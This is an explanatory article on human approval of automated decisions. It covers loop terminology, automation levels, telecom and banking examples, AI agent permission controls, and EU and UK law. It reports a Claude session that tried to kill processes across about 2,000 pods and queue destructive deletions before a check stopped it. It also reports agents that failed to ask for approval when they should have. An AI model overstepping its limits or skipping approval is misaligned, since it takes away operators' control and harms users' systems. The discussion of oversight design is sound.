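# Human approval of automated decisions before they run: when it is used and why it is phased out

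## What does it mean for a person to approve an automated decision before it runs?

In human approval of automated decisions, usually called human in the loop, software works out what to do but doesn't act until a person says yes. For example, a flight computer holds a planned descent until the crew enables it, and a coding agent, an AI program that writes and runs code, asks the programmer before it deletes a file. Organisations tend to require approval while a system is new or where a mistake would be serious, and many intend to give it up later. In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), practitioners agreed almost unanimously that human in the loop was the present default, and many expected to move to looser supervision in time. One, speaking of the energy industry, described building confidence in a system until it was possible to "incrementally release the human".

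Two companies can both report having a human in the loop and mean different things. At one, an engineer reads each proposal and sometimes sends it back, while at the other, proposals appear on a screen and go ahead if no one responds within ten minutes. Breaking an automated decision into its parts helps distinguish these arrangements.

### Where the approval step sits

An automated decision has four steps. The software observes (collects data), analyses the data to work out what is going on, decides on an action, and executes it. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the process in much the same way and points out that a designer can automate each step to a different degree. For instance, a system can do all the observing and analysing but leave the choice to a person. Engineers call a system a closed loop when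 software runs the whole cycle with nobody in between. The approval step comes between deciding and executing, when the software has chosen an action and waits for a person, called the reviewer, to say yes or no.

Suppose a telecom operator uses software to maintain a national mobile network. The operator and its figures are invented. The software proposes 1,200 repairs a day, or 50 an hour around the clock. Its error rate, the share of proposed repairs that are wrong, is 1%, or 12 repairs a day. A reviewer needs six minutes to check each proposal. Real operators use a scale of autonomous network levels, from 0 to 5, to rate how much of the running of their network they leave to software.

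Suppose traffic through a mobile phone mast drops to zero at three in the morning. The software compares the mast with its neighbours, reads the error log and diagnoses a frozen radio unit. It could reroute traffic or call out a technician, but it proposes restarting the unit. The restart doesn't run until a reviewer accepts it, and the mast stays out of service in the meantime. A restart will restore service if the diagnosis is right, but it may make things worse if the real problem is a failing power supply.

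The reviewer comes late in this sequence, so mistakes from the earlier steps carry over into the proposal. Software that gathers information often also filters it. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) describes displays for controllers that highlight some items and, at the extreme, hide others. If the repair software never fetched the reading from the power supply, the proposal to restart the radio will look sound, and the reviewer would have to look beyond the proposal to find the mistake.

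The meaning of an approval also depends on which part of the action the person approves. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who accepts a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of one command. For example, the plan to restart a frozen radio unit may be right while the command names the wrong mast.

### In, on and out of the loop

A human is in the loop when the system cannot carry out a decision until a person approves it. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or reverse it. A human is out of the loop when the system acts and no person can intervene.

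The three terms are familiar from the debate over autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) used them to distinguish robots that select targets and deliver force only on a human command, robots whose operator can override them, and robots that need no human input. The US Defense Department's term for the second kind was "human-supervised autonomous weapon system", according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013). *Losing Humanity* added that a weapon with a human on the loop is effectively out of the loop where supervision is very limited, a point that applies well outside warfare.

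*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces the vague image of a loop with a distinction based on the person's causal role. A person is in the loop if the process can't produce a decision without their contribution, and on the loop if the process runs without them but they can redirect it. In practice, one can tell which role a person has by what happens when they do nothing. If an automated restart then never runs, the reviewer is in the loop; if it runs anyway, the reviewer is on the loop. A reviewer whose signature is required is still in the loop even if signing has become routine.

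A person's role can differ from one part of a system to another. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks its driver to confirm each lane change, chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to step in. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route, but can at most adjust the braking settings beforehand. The telecom reviewer may likewise be in the loop for the decision to restart a mast and out of it for the commands that follow.

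A reviewer who clicks "accept" 1,200 times without reading still meets the definition of being in the loop. Baum and Laux reserve the phrase "human oversight" for people on the loop who have the preparation and the means to intervene. They conclude that serious monitoring may protect better than perfunctory approval, and *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts their distinction. Whether monitoring does protect better in a given case depends on the share of wrong proposals that reviewers reject (the catch rate) and on how quickly a person on the loop can undo damage.

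Not everyone uses these terms this way. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) reserves "human in the loop" for agents that make most routine decisions themselves and call on people for exceptions and high-risk cases. Under the definitions above, those agents have a human in the loop only for the actions they hold for approval. The paper uses "AI in the loop" for cases where a person decides with software's advice.

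### Three rungs of a 1978 scale

Engineers were grading the division of work between people and computers well before AI agents became a concern. The ten-level scale of automation began in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people control remote underwater vehicles that can do part of the work themselves. The scale runs from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. A later version from the National Research Council has ten levels and the one in Sheridan's *Automation as alien* (2014) has nine, but both have the same three middle levels, which matter most for approval.

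| Level | What the computer does | If the person stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Executes its suggestion if the person approves | Nothing runs |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then executes | The action runs when time is up |
| 7 | Executes, then informs the person | The action has already run |

At level 5, the software restarts the frozen radio unit only after the reviewer approves. At level 6, it announces the restart and goes ahead unless somebody objects in time, so the usefulness of the veto depends on the length of the window. A careful check takes six minutes, so with a five-minute window the restart would begin before the reviewer had finished, even if they opened the proposal immediately.

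At level 7, the software restarts the unit and notifies a person, who can then only roll back the change, meaning return the system to its earlier state. An engineer can restore an old configuration file this way, but no one can restore the calls that a restart cut off. A level 7 system therefore has a human on the loop only as long as the person notified can still do something useful in response.

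Sheridan regards the question of whether operators should stay in the loop as "not a binary choice", since there are many levels to choose from. Baum and Laux object that the scale treats the step from level 5 to level 6 like the others. At level 5 a decision runs only if the person approves it, but at level 6 it runs unless the person stops it. The two views can be combined. Below level 5, the levels describe how much help a person gets in deciding, which does vary by degree. Removing approval means moving from level 5 to level 6, so the person's silence lets a decision run instead of blocking it.

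Newer scales for AI agents descend from this one, according to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026). *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The approver comes fourth because at that level the agent does nearly everything alone and asks for approval only in specified risky situations. An agent that had to ask before every action would rank much lower, however capable it was. Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. If they are right, better software does not remove the approver unless somebody decides to.

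### Consent and exception in the cockpit

In aviation, the two sides of that line are called management by consent and management by exception. Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a NASA memorandum, defined management by consent as a situation in which the automation operates by itself toward its goals but needs the pilot's consent before each new phase of flight or certain critical procedures. Under management by exception, the automation does everything the flight requires unless the pilot objects. Management by consent corresponds to level 5, and management by exception to level 6 and, more loosely, level 7. Billings's example of consent was the Airbus A320, which would not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot enabled it. He knew of no earlier aircraft that worked this way.

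Billings valued consent because it kept pilots aware of what the automation was about to do and let them stop it. But the consent had to be informed, and Billings thought researchers did not yet know how to keep it from becoming "perfunctory". Designers could not solve this by adding tasks that only prove pilots are present, because pilots resent such tasks and find ways around them.

In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents strongly preferred management by consent, and the reason they gave most often was control. Their preference shifted toward management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was not very critical. The survey recorded what pilots want, which may differ from what keeps them safe. But the conditions that shifted their preference are much like those in a network control room, where 50 proposals arrive every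 hour and most concern a single mast.

Management by exception makes it hard to know when to intervene. Dekker and Woods studied this problem with air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*. Under the plans they examined, aircraft would choose more of their own flight paths and controllers would step in only for exceptions. Early on, a controller has little evidence to justify overruling the aircraft, and by the time the evidence is clear, there may be too little time to act on it. A reviewer at an approval step doesn't have to choose when to intervene, because the action doesn't run until the reviewer approves it.

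### What defines an approval step

Four features determine whether approving a decision before it runs gives a person any real power. The first is what the reviewer sees. A reviewer shown only "restart mast, accept or reject" has to trust the system, while one who also sees the error log, the readings from neighbouring masts and the state of the power supply can reach their own view. Baum and Laux ask whether a person could in principle form the same judgment by independent means. A judge can do this by weighing a computer's risk score against the rest of the case, but a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only through a computer-generated overlay has no independent view and is a weaker check on that overlay. Reviewers with good information can still make mistakes. The thirty pilots in *Management by consent in human-machine systems* often missed conflicts in the actions they were approving.

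The reviewer also needs six minutes to check each proposal, and a shorter deadline would force them to guess. The agent must also ask before it acts. If it has already done something irreversible, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls the exchange "notification rather than control".

If nobody answers a proposal, the software can hold it indefinitely, cancel it, pass it to another person or run it. Running it makes the step a level 6 veto, regardless of the button's label. Because 99 of every 100 proposals are correct, holding an unanswered one usually means that a mast stays broken for longer.

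The reviewer must also be free to refuse. That requires a working "reject" button, preferably a way to modify the proposal or pause the system, and an employer who does not punish refusals. Suppose the telecom operator ranked its engineers by the number of proposals they cleared per shift and demanded a written explanation only when they refused one. The approval step would look the same on a diagram, but refusing would be harder for the engineers than accepting. Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer quoted in *Losing Humanity*, favoured autonomous weapons but still held that oversight would not be effective if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp".

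### Labelling beforehand and appeals afterwards

In machine learning, "human in the loop" can also mean a person who labels training data, for example an engineer who marks thousands of old alarms as "power fault" or "radio fault" so that the software learns to tell them apart. This labelling affects what the software proposes later, but it doesn't hold up any decision for approval. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase to three sources: aviation, where the human prevents harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises; and machine learning, where the human supplies data. The three now overlap, because developers can use a reviewer's answers to train the next version of the model.

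The checks at the other end come after the action. An engineer may read through the day's repairs each evening. Baum and Laux class this as a delayed form of being on the loop, because it can change how the system behaves in future but comes too late for the decision under review. An appeal comes later still, and only if somebody outside the organisation complains. People served by a mast that went offline at three in the morning may never learn that software restarted it. A subscriber who does complain about a dead phone line may get an apology, a refund and a corrected setting, but none of these undoes the outage.

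## Which decisions are held for a person's approval?

Some of the decisions that automated systems propose matter far more than others. Of the 1,200 repairs a day in the telecom example, most would restart equipment that has already failed, while a few would change settings that every phone in the country depends on. The operator has to choose which repairs to hold for approval, because holding them all would delay repairs to broken masts, and holding none would mean that nobody checks the changes that could cause a national outage.

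### Reasons to wait for a person

When a system is new, nobody knows its error rate. The operator can put its figure at 1% only because engineers have checked many past proposals. On the first day, it might as easily have been 10%. OpenAI tested Operator, an early web-browsing agent, on 100 sample tasks. According to Sherwood News, it made a consequential mistake 13% of the time, such as emailing the wrong person or setting the wrong date for a medication reminder. OpenAI then added safeguards that cut the rate by about 90%. Newness is a temporary reason for requiring approval, because every proposal a reviewer checks adds to the record. Utah's pilots of AI prescribing loosen supervision as that record grows.

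Other reasons for requiring approval last longer. Nobody can unsend an email that the wrong person has read, so any useful check has to happen before it is sent. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic graded the harm done by its coding agent, Claude Code, from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file on the user's own machine scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

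That scale combines reversibility with reach, meaning how many people or systems a mistake would affect. Actions that look harmless individually can have a wide reach when repeated. In one session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs programs, and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips. An automated check stopped it. A reviewer who saw only one of those commands might have had no reason to object, so an organisation has to measure the reach of the whole batch.

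Sometimes the system lacks the context or the values to choose well. Suppose a storm leaves the operator with backup power for one of two masts, one beside a hospital and the other in a village without landlines. An engineer may know from a phone call that the hospital has its own radio system, and the operator could add that fact to its records. But more data would not settle how to weigh the patients against the villagers.

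In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, Dan Leiva, the founder of an AI advisory firm, sorts decisions by how much judgment they need. Software can route parcels by fixed rules, a person should look at an unusual return, and a person must make the final decision when it raises regulatory, legal or ethical questions. Leiva also wants companies to name the individual responsible and let that person stop the process without penalty. Having someone to answer for a decision is itself a reason to require approval, and in some fields the law demands it. A signature gives the organisation someone to hold responsible, but it improves the decision only if the signer can judge the proposal.

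All these reasons apply only when there is time to wait. If a digger cuts a cable, traffic may overload the remaining links within a minute or two, but a reviewer needs six minutes to check a proposal. Approval would come too late, however serious a mistake would be. The operator can instead decide beforehand which emergency actions the software may take, or let it take a temporary step, which engineers can reverse, while a person considers the permanent one.

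An essay on the legal-commentary site Mondaq sorts AI agents by the consequences of what they can do and by whether a person can understand their operations in time. When the consequences are serious and a person can't understand the operations in time, as with agents that orchestrate payments together with other companies' agents, the essay concludes that a human in the loop is now impossible "in the very scenarios that need it most". This conclusion combines two separate obstacles, speed and complexity. Speed is often a choice, since many payments can wait an hour, but the extra hour doesn't help a reviewer who can't follow what the agents did. The essay advises holding off in such cases until tools for supervising agents improve, unless the business case is compelling and the team is very experienced.

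### Six actions in a telecom network

The table applies these tests to six actions that the operator's software might propose. A cell is the area that one radio unit covers. A router is a device that directs traffic, and a routing filter is a rule that limits which routes the router accepts from its neighbours or passes on to them.

| Proposed action | Can engineers undo it? | Reach of a mistake | Time to wait | Before it runs |
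|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a frozen radio unit | Mostly, within minutes | One mast, already out of service | Little | No approval |
| Reroute traffic around a cut cable | Yes, within seconds | A region, if the other route overloads | Almost none | No approval, within a preset load limit |
| Switch off spare cells at night to save power | Yes, within minutes | Hundreds of masts | Days | One approval for the schedule |
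| Install new software on 300 masts | Slowly, sometimes only on site | 300 masts | Days | Approval, then a few masts at a time |
| Change a routing filter | Only if they can still reach the routers | The whole network | Usually hours | Approval every time |
| Cut off a phone line suspected of scam calls | The line, but not the calls it missed | One customer | Some | Approval, with a limit on outgoing calls meanwhile |

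The restart is the easiest to let run without approval, because the mast is already down and a wrong diagnosis would affect only that mast. The power-saving schedule requires a value judgment about how much coverage to give up for a smaller electricity bill, which a manager can make once instead of every night.

The number of people a decision affects is a poor guide on its own to whether it needs approval. If the software is wrong about the phone line, only one customer suffers, but that customer may need to call an ambulance. Limiting the line to emergency calls and a few outgoing calls an hour would stop most of the fraud and give a reviewer time to check the case.

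The risk of changing a routing filter is easy to underrate because the change takes one short command. In July 2022, staff at Rogers, a Canadian operator, removed such a filter during an upgrade. Routes flooded the core of the network, and more than 12 million customers lost service. The engineers' own access depended on the same core, and they needed about 14 hours to find the cause. Xona Partners, consultants who examined the outage for Canada's telecom regulator, found that Rogers had first rated the upgrade as high risk. After the earlier steps went well, its risk-assessment algorithm lowered the rating to low for the step that removed the filter. The success of those steps didn't show that this one was safe, because removing the filter could affect more of the network.

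### Sorting in IT departments and banks

IT departments have long sorted changes in a similar way. ITIL, a widely used guide to running IT services, divides them into standard, normal and emergency changes. A standard change is a low-risk, well-understood procedure that someone has authorised in advance, such as replacing a failed disk. A normal change waits until someone with the right authority has assessed it. An emergency change, such as closing a security hole that attackers are already using, also needs authorisation, but fewer people are involved, they decide faster, and staff may finish the paperwork afterwards.

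With pre-authorisation, a person approves a type of action instead of each action. If the telecom operator made restarts a standard change, an engineer would approve the procedure and its limits, for instance no more than five restarts in one district per hour, but not each restart. The scheme depends on staff labelling changes honestly, and those who want to avoid a queue have a reason to call a change standard or urgent.

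Banks and corporate finance departments use a stricter arrangement for payments. One employee enters the payment and another, with a separate login, releases it. This is called dual control or the four-eyes principle, and it suits payments because they are hard to reverse and attract theft. Many firms require it only above a certain amount, so that a clerk may be able to pay a small bill alone, or add a further approver for large sums.

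Requiring two people to release a payment protects better against theft by one person than against a mistake they both make. In August 2020, Citibank meant to send $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but sent them nearly $900 million. The bank had correctly held the payment for approval, but all three people who approved it misread the payment software's settings in the same way. Some lenders refused to return the money, and the bank won its claim only on appeal in 2022.

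### What personal agents ask their users

AI agents that act in a person's own accounts also take some actions alone and hold others for approval. OpenAI introduced such agents, called dots, in September 2026. According to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), users choose a dot's task, the apps it can reach and how far it may act alone. Dots start with built-in rules for when to act and when to ask, according to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, and users can add their own. When a dot looks for useful work in the background, its tools are read-only, so it can't send messages or change anything in an app.

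Dots use ChatGPT's existing app controls. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four settings. Under "Always ask", ChatGPT needs permission even to read from a connected app. "Allow read actions" lets it read freely but not make changes, and "Allow low-risk actions" also allows less risky changes. "Allow all actions" removes the prompts. OpenAI leaves this last setting out of the standard account-wide menu, though it may appear for a single app.

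OpenAI's test of risk resembles the one for the telecom network. An action may need more review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo. The company's examples include sending an invitation, editing a record, changing who can see a file, buying something and sharing health information. Whether ChatGPT asks for approval also depends on the user's settings, the app and the employer's policies, and it may refuse an action instead of asking.

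Purchases go through a fixed approval step. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes, describes a payment feature called ChatGPT Wallet. Before a dot pays, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then authorises the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. Meta's agent, Muse, works similarly, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026). The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you* reported that OpenAI also plans to let users set spending limits and conditions for particular products. A dot could then buy within those limits without a fresh approval, much as an IT department runs a standard change.

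An approval rule has little value if the agent doesn't follow it. OpenAI trained an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, to ask before taking actions that affect the outside world. In tests published in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the agent asked in 91% of the cases where it should have, a figure OpenAI considered an underestimate. It asked every time before completing a payment or changing permissions, and 99.9% of the time before sending a high-stakes message. OpenAI has since withdrawn the product, so these results don't describe dots, but they show that an agent that judges for itself when to ask can fail to ask when it should.

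Asking for approval too often is also a problem. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026) reported that when OpenAI opened dots to more subscribers on 2 December 2026, it said dots had become less likely to ask for permission the user had already given, while still checking before important actions. This works if the agent and the user agree on how far a permission extends. A user who approved an invoice to one client may not have meant to approve next month's invoice, or one for twice the amount.

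In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate program, called a classifier, examines each action and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. It takes the destination into account, since sending code to a team's private repository is routine but sending it to a public one would leak it. It should never approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside party. If Claude Code can make no progress after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

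### Escalation when the system is uncertain

A system can also sort case by case, acting when the answer is clear and passing doubtful cases to a person. The classic theory of this approach, called escalation by uncertainty, comes from the engineer C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Chow studied machines that assign patterns to categories, for example by deciding which letter a printed mark represents. The machine may also decline to answer, which Chow called rejecting the pattern, a different sense of the word from a reviewer rejecting a proposal.

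Suppose the software assigns a probability *p* to its most likely diagnosis. If it acts, it will be wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the average cost of acting is (1 − *p*) times the cost of an error. If it escalates, the operator pays the cost of asking. Assuming that a correct action costs nothing, the software should escalate when

1 − *p* > *t*, where *t* = cost of asking ÷ cost of an error.

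If asking a person costs $10 and a wrong restart costs $200, *t* is 0.05, and the software should escalate any diagnosis with a probability below 95%. If a wrong reroute costs $1,000, the cutoff is 99%. Chow's rule therefore accounts for the cost of a mistake as well as its likelihood, provided that the operator sets a separate threshold for each type of action.

Chow proved that, when the probabilities are accurate, no other rule makes fewer errors while escalating the same share of cases. With the threshold at 95%, the next 100 cases to be escalated would each have a probability of being correct just above 95%, so reviewing them could catch about five errors. The rule uses the same fixed penalty for every escalation. An operator whose reviewers sometimes accept wrong proposals would have to add those missed errors to the penalty.

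The main weakness of a confidence threshold is that it never escalates a confident error. Suppose 60 of the 1,200 daily repairs fall below the threshold, including seven of the day's 12 wrong ones. Reviewers see 60 proposals instead of 1,200, but the other five wrong repairs run without review. This happens even if the probabilities are accurate, since a diagnosis with a 99% probability of being right is still wrong one time in a hundred.

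Inaccurate probabilities are more dangerous because the errors can come in groups. Suppose a new model of radio unit stops reporting its traffic after an update, although phones still work. In all the software's past data, a reading of zero meant a frozen unit, so it assigns that diagnosis a probability of 99% at 300 masts and restarts them all, cutting off every call in progress. A higher threshold would not have helped much, because the software lacks the one fact that would have lowered its confidence.

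Some organisations therefore also check whether the system was built to handle the kind of case in question. Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer at the IT services company Cognizant, told TechTarget that its agents can flag another agent's transaction as out of scope or out of context and call in a person. Here, the checking agent would have to recognise that the new radio units were unfamiliar, and it might not if it learned from the same records. A fixed rule that holds any batch of more than 20 restarts would stop the mistake whatever probability the software assigned. For the same reason, a change to a routing filter should wait for a reviewer even when the software assigns it a 99.9% chance of being right.

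## When does the law require a person to decide?

The telecom operator can choose whether a person approves a mast restart. The law limits that choice for other decisions, such as whether to act on a face match. But laws on human oversight rarely require a person to approve each decision before it runs. More often, they require that somebody be able to step in, or that the people affected be able to demand a human review afterwards.

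### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, lending, policing and border control. The current wording of its human oversight rules, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to halt the system safely.

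Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Knowing about the bias doesn't necessarily prevent it, and Article 14 sets no minimum review time or share of errors that overseers must catch, which would show whether oversight works.

If a company uses a high-risk program to reject weak job applications, Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a recruiter to approve each rejection, provided that a trained employee "on the loop" can monitor the program, reverse its rejections and switch it off. Oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a provider might conclude that a particular system needs an approval step, but the Act doesn't require one for high-risk systems in general.

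The EU AI Act requires human approval in remote biometric identification, which means identifying people by their faces, voices or other traits without their active involvement. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate checks matter because a second person adds little by only reading the first one's conclusion. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give examples of what counts as remote identification and what doesn't. A stadium that compares camera footage with a database after an incident is using it. A power plant that scans faces at its gate isn't, because the people entering present themselves to the camera.

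EU or national law can lift the two-person rule for police, border, migration and asylum authorities where it considers the rule disproportionate, even though these authorities can detain someone because of a match. Police also need authorisation to search recorded material for a particular suspect, such as a known robber in footage from nearby stations. The authorisation must come from a court, or from an administrative body whose decisions a court can review. It covers the search and not each match, but the Act also bars police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the basis of a match.

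### Start dates and network software

Article 14 doesn't bind anyone yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them days before that date. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

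The delay happened partly because the standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the new dates are fixed and don't depend on the standards, so a further postponement would need another change in the law.

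Systems already in use when the rules start to apply will fall under them only if their design changes significantly. A company that installs a hiring program in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without having to meet Article 14. But public authorities must bring their older systems into line by 2 August 2030, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald.

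These rules may not apply to the telecom operator's repair software. Public communications networks count as digital infrastructure under the EU directive on critical entities, but AI used to run such infrastructure is high-risk only if it is a "safety component". Under the Commission's draft interpretation, the software must directly protect the infrastructure from physical harm, and the operator must be one that its government has designated as a critical entity.

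Under this reading, the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud data centre as high-risk, but not software that optimises a network, predicts its load or manages trouble tickets. A program that restarts frozen radio units is therefore almost certainly not high-risk.

Software that changes routing filters is a harder case, because a mistake could cut off emergency calls across the country. Under the amending law, reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), tools used solely for non-safety purposes such as optimisation or automation are not safety components, but any system whose failure would endanger health and safety is. *Are telcos ready for the EU AI Act*, from the telecom industry association TM Forum, includes a warning that operators' network optimisation and security tools may well be classed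 as high-risk.

The Commission's examples, however, exclude software that forecasts imbalances in an electricity grid from the high-risk category, because its link to harm is indirect even though a bad forecast could disrupt the supply. The same reasoning would exclude the routing software. But the examples are still drafts, and the Commission wrote them before the amending law took effect, so the question remains open. If the routing software were high-risk, the operator would have to give trained staff the means to monitor and stop it, but Article 14 wouldn't require the staff to approve each change.

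### Automated decisions about individuals

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, comes closer to requiring a person to decide. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This may well cover cutting off a subscriber's line on suspicion of fraud, because losing phone service could be a significant enough effect, but it doesn't cover restarting a mast, which isn't a decision about any individual.

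An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The operator can therefore have an employee decide each disconnection or, if one of these exceptions applies, let software decide and have an employee review the cases in which a customer objects. If software decides, the customer may have no phone until somebody looks at the objection.

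An operator that takes the first route can't satisfy Article 22 with a token signature. Guidelines adopted by the EU's data protection authorities in 2018 require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. An employee who sees only a fraud score and a "disconnect" button wouldn't qualify. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this test to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic.

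The UK's data protection regulator has warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they really assessed its output. A high agreement rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers are careful, because even a careful reviewer will accept about 99% of proposals if 99% are right. Organisations therefore need other evidence, such as records of what reviewers examined and which proposals they reversed.

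The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores predicting how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan, and the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score behind the refusal. SCHUFA gave the score and an outline of its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions and it only supplied them with information.

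The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges were concerned that a different ruling would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA could avoid Article 22 by pointing to the lender, and the lender couldn't explain a score whose calculation it didn't know.

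The ruling therefore extends Article 22 to systems that only analyse. A bank employee may make the final choice, but the decision can still count as automated if it depends almost entirely on the score. The Court didn't say how heavily a lender can rely on the score before this happens. A lender that regularly approves people with poor scores after looking at their income has a better case that its decisions aren't automated than one that almost never does.

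In a later case, a mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used their data to reach its result, and that a complicated formula wouldn't be enough. Without such an explanation, a customer would find it hard to contest the decision, even before a sympathetic reviewer.

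### The looser British rule

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations can now generally make significant decisions by software alone without meeting one of the EU's exceptions. They must tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnicity or religion.

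The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", and it allows ministers to specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful. The EU has left that question mainly to regulators and courts. Ministers could settle it faster and more clearly, but they could also count a quick click of approval as meaningful.

For the suspected scam line, the two regimes differ less than they appear to. An EU operator would first have to show that automation was necessary for the contract or that another exception applied, while a British operator could usually skip that step. Both could then disconnect the line at once and bring in a person only if the customer complained. The customer's protection would then depend on how quickly a reviewer responds and whether that reviewer can restore the line.

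### Human judgment over the use of force

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, a policy on autonomy in weapons issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". No person has to approve each strike, because a commander can exercise judgment earlier, when deciding where, when and why to use a weapon that will then find its own targets. In a 2018 paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning could vary with the weapon and the kind of warfare.

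The directive does require senior officials to review and approve most weapons that would select and attack targets without further human input, once before formal development and again before forces use them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. This resembles a pre-authorised change in an IT department, although a mistake can kill people. The directive also requires testing, and a weapon that can't complete an attack within its set limits must stop or request further instructions from its operator.

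The war that the US and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 tested whether people can exercise judgment at high speed. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. If checking a target properly took an hour, about 42 people would have had to work around the clock. The time officers actually spent on each target depends on how many of them shared the work and how many targets they had prepared before the war.

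One strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children, according to Newsweek. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. But Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Defense Department had not released its findings by 26 November.

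Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. Both statements can be true, because a person may have approved the strike without the sources or the time to discover that the information behind it was wrong.

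Directive 3000.09 doesn't settle whether the officers had enough time. It governs weapon systems, and its reviews don't clearly cover a program that recommends targets for people to strike. Even where the directive applies, the word "appropriate" sets no minimum time per target or maximum number of targets per officer. The law of war separately requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify that a target is military, but commanders who want to strike quickly may conclude that little checking is feasible.

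### Does requiring a person protect anyone?

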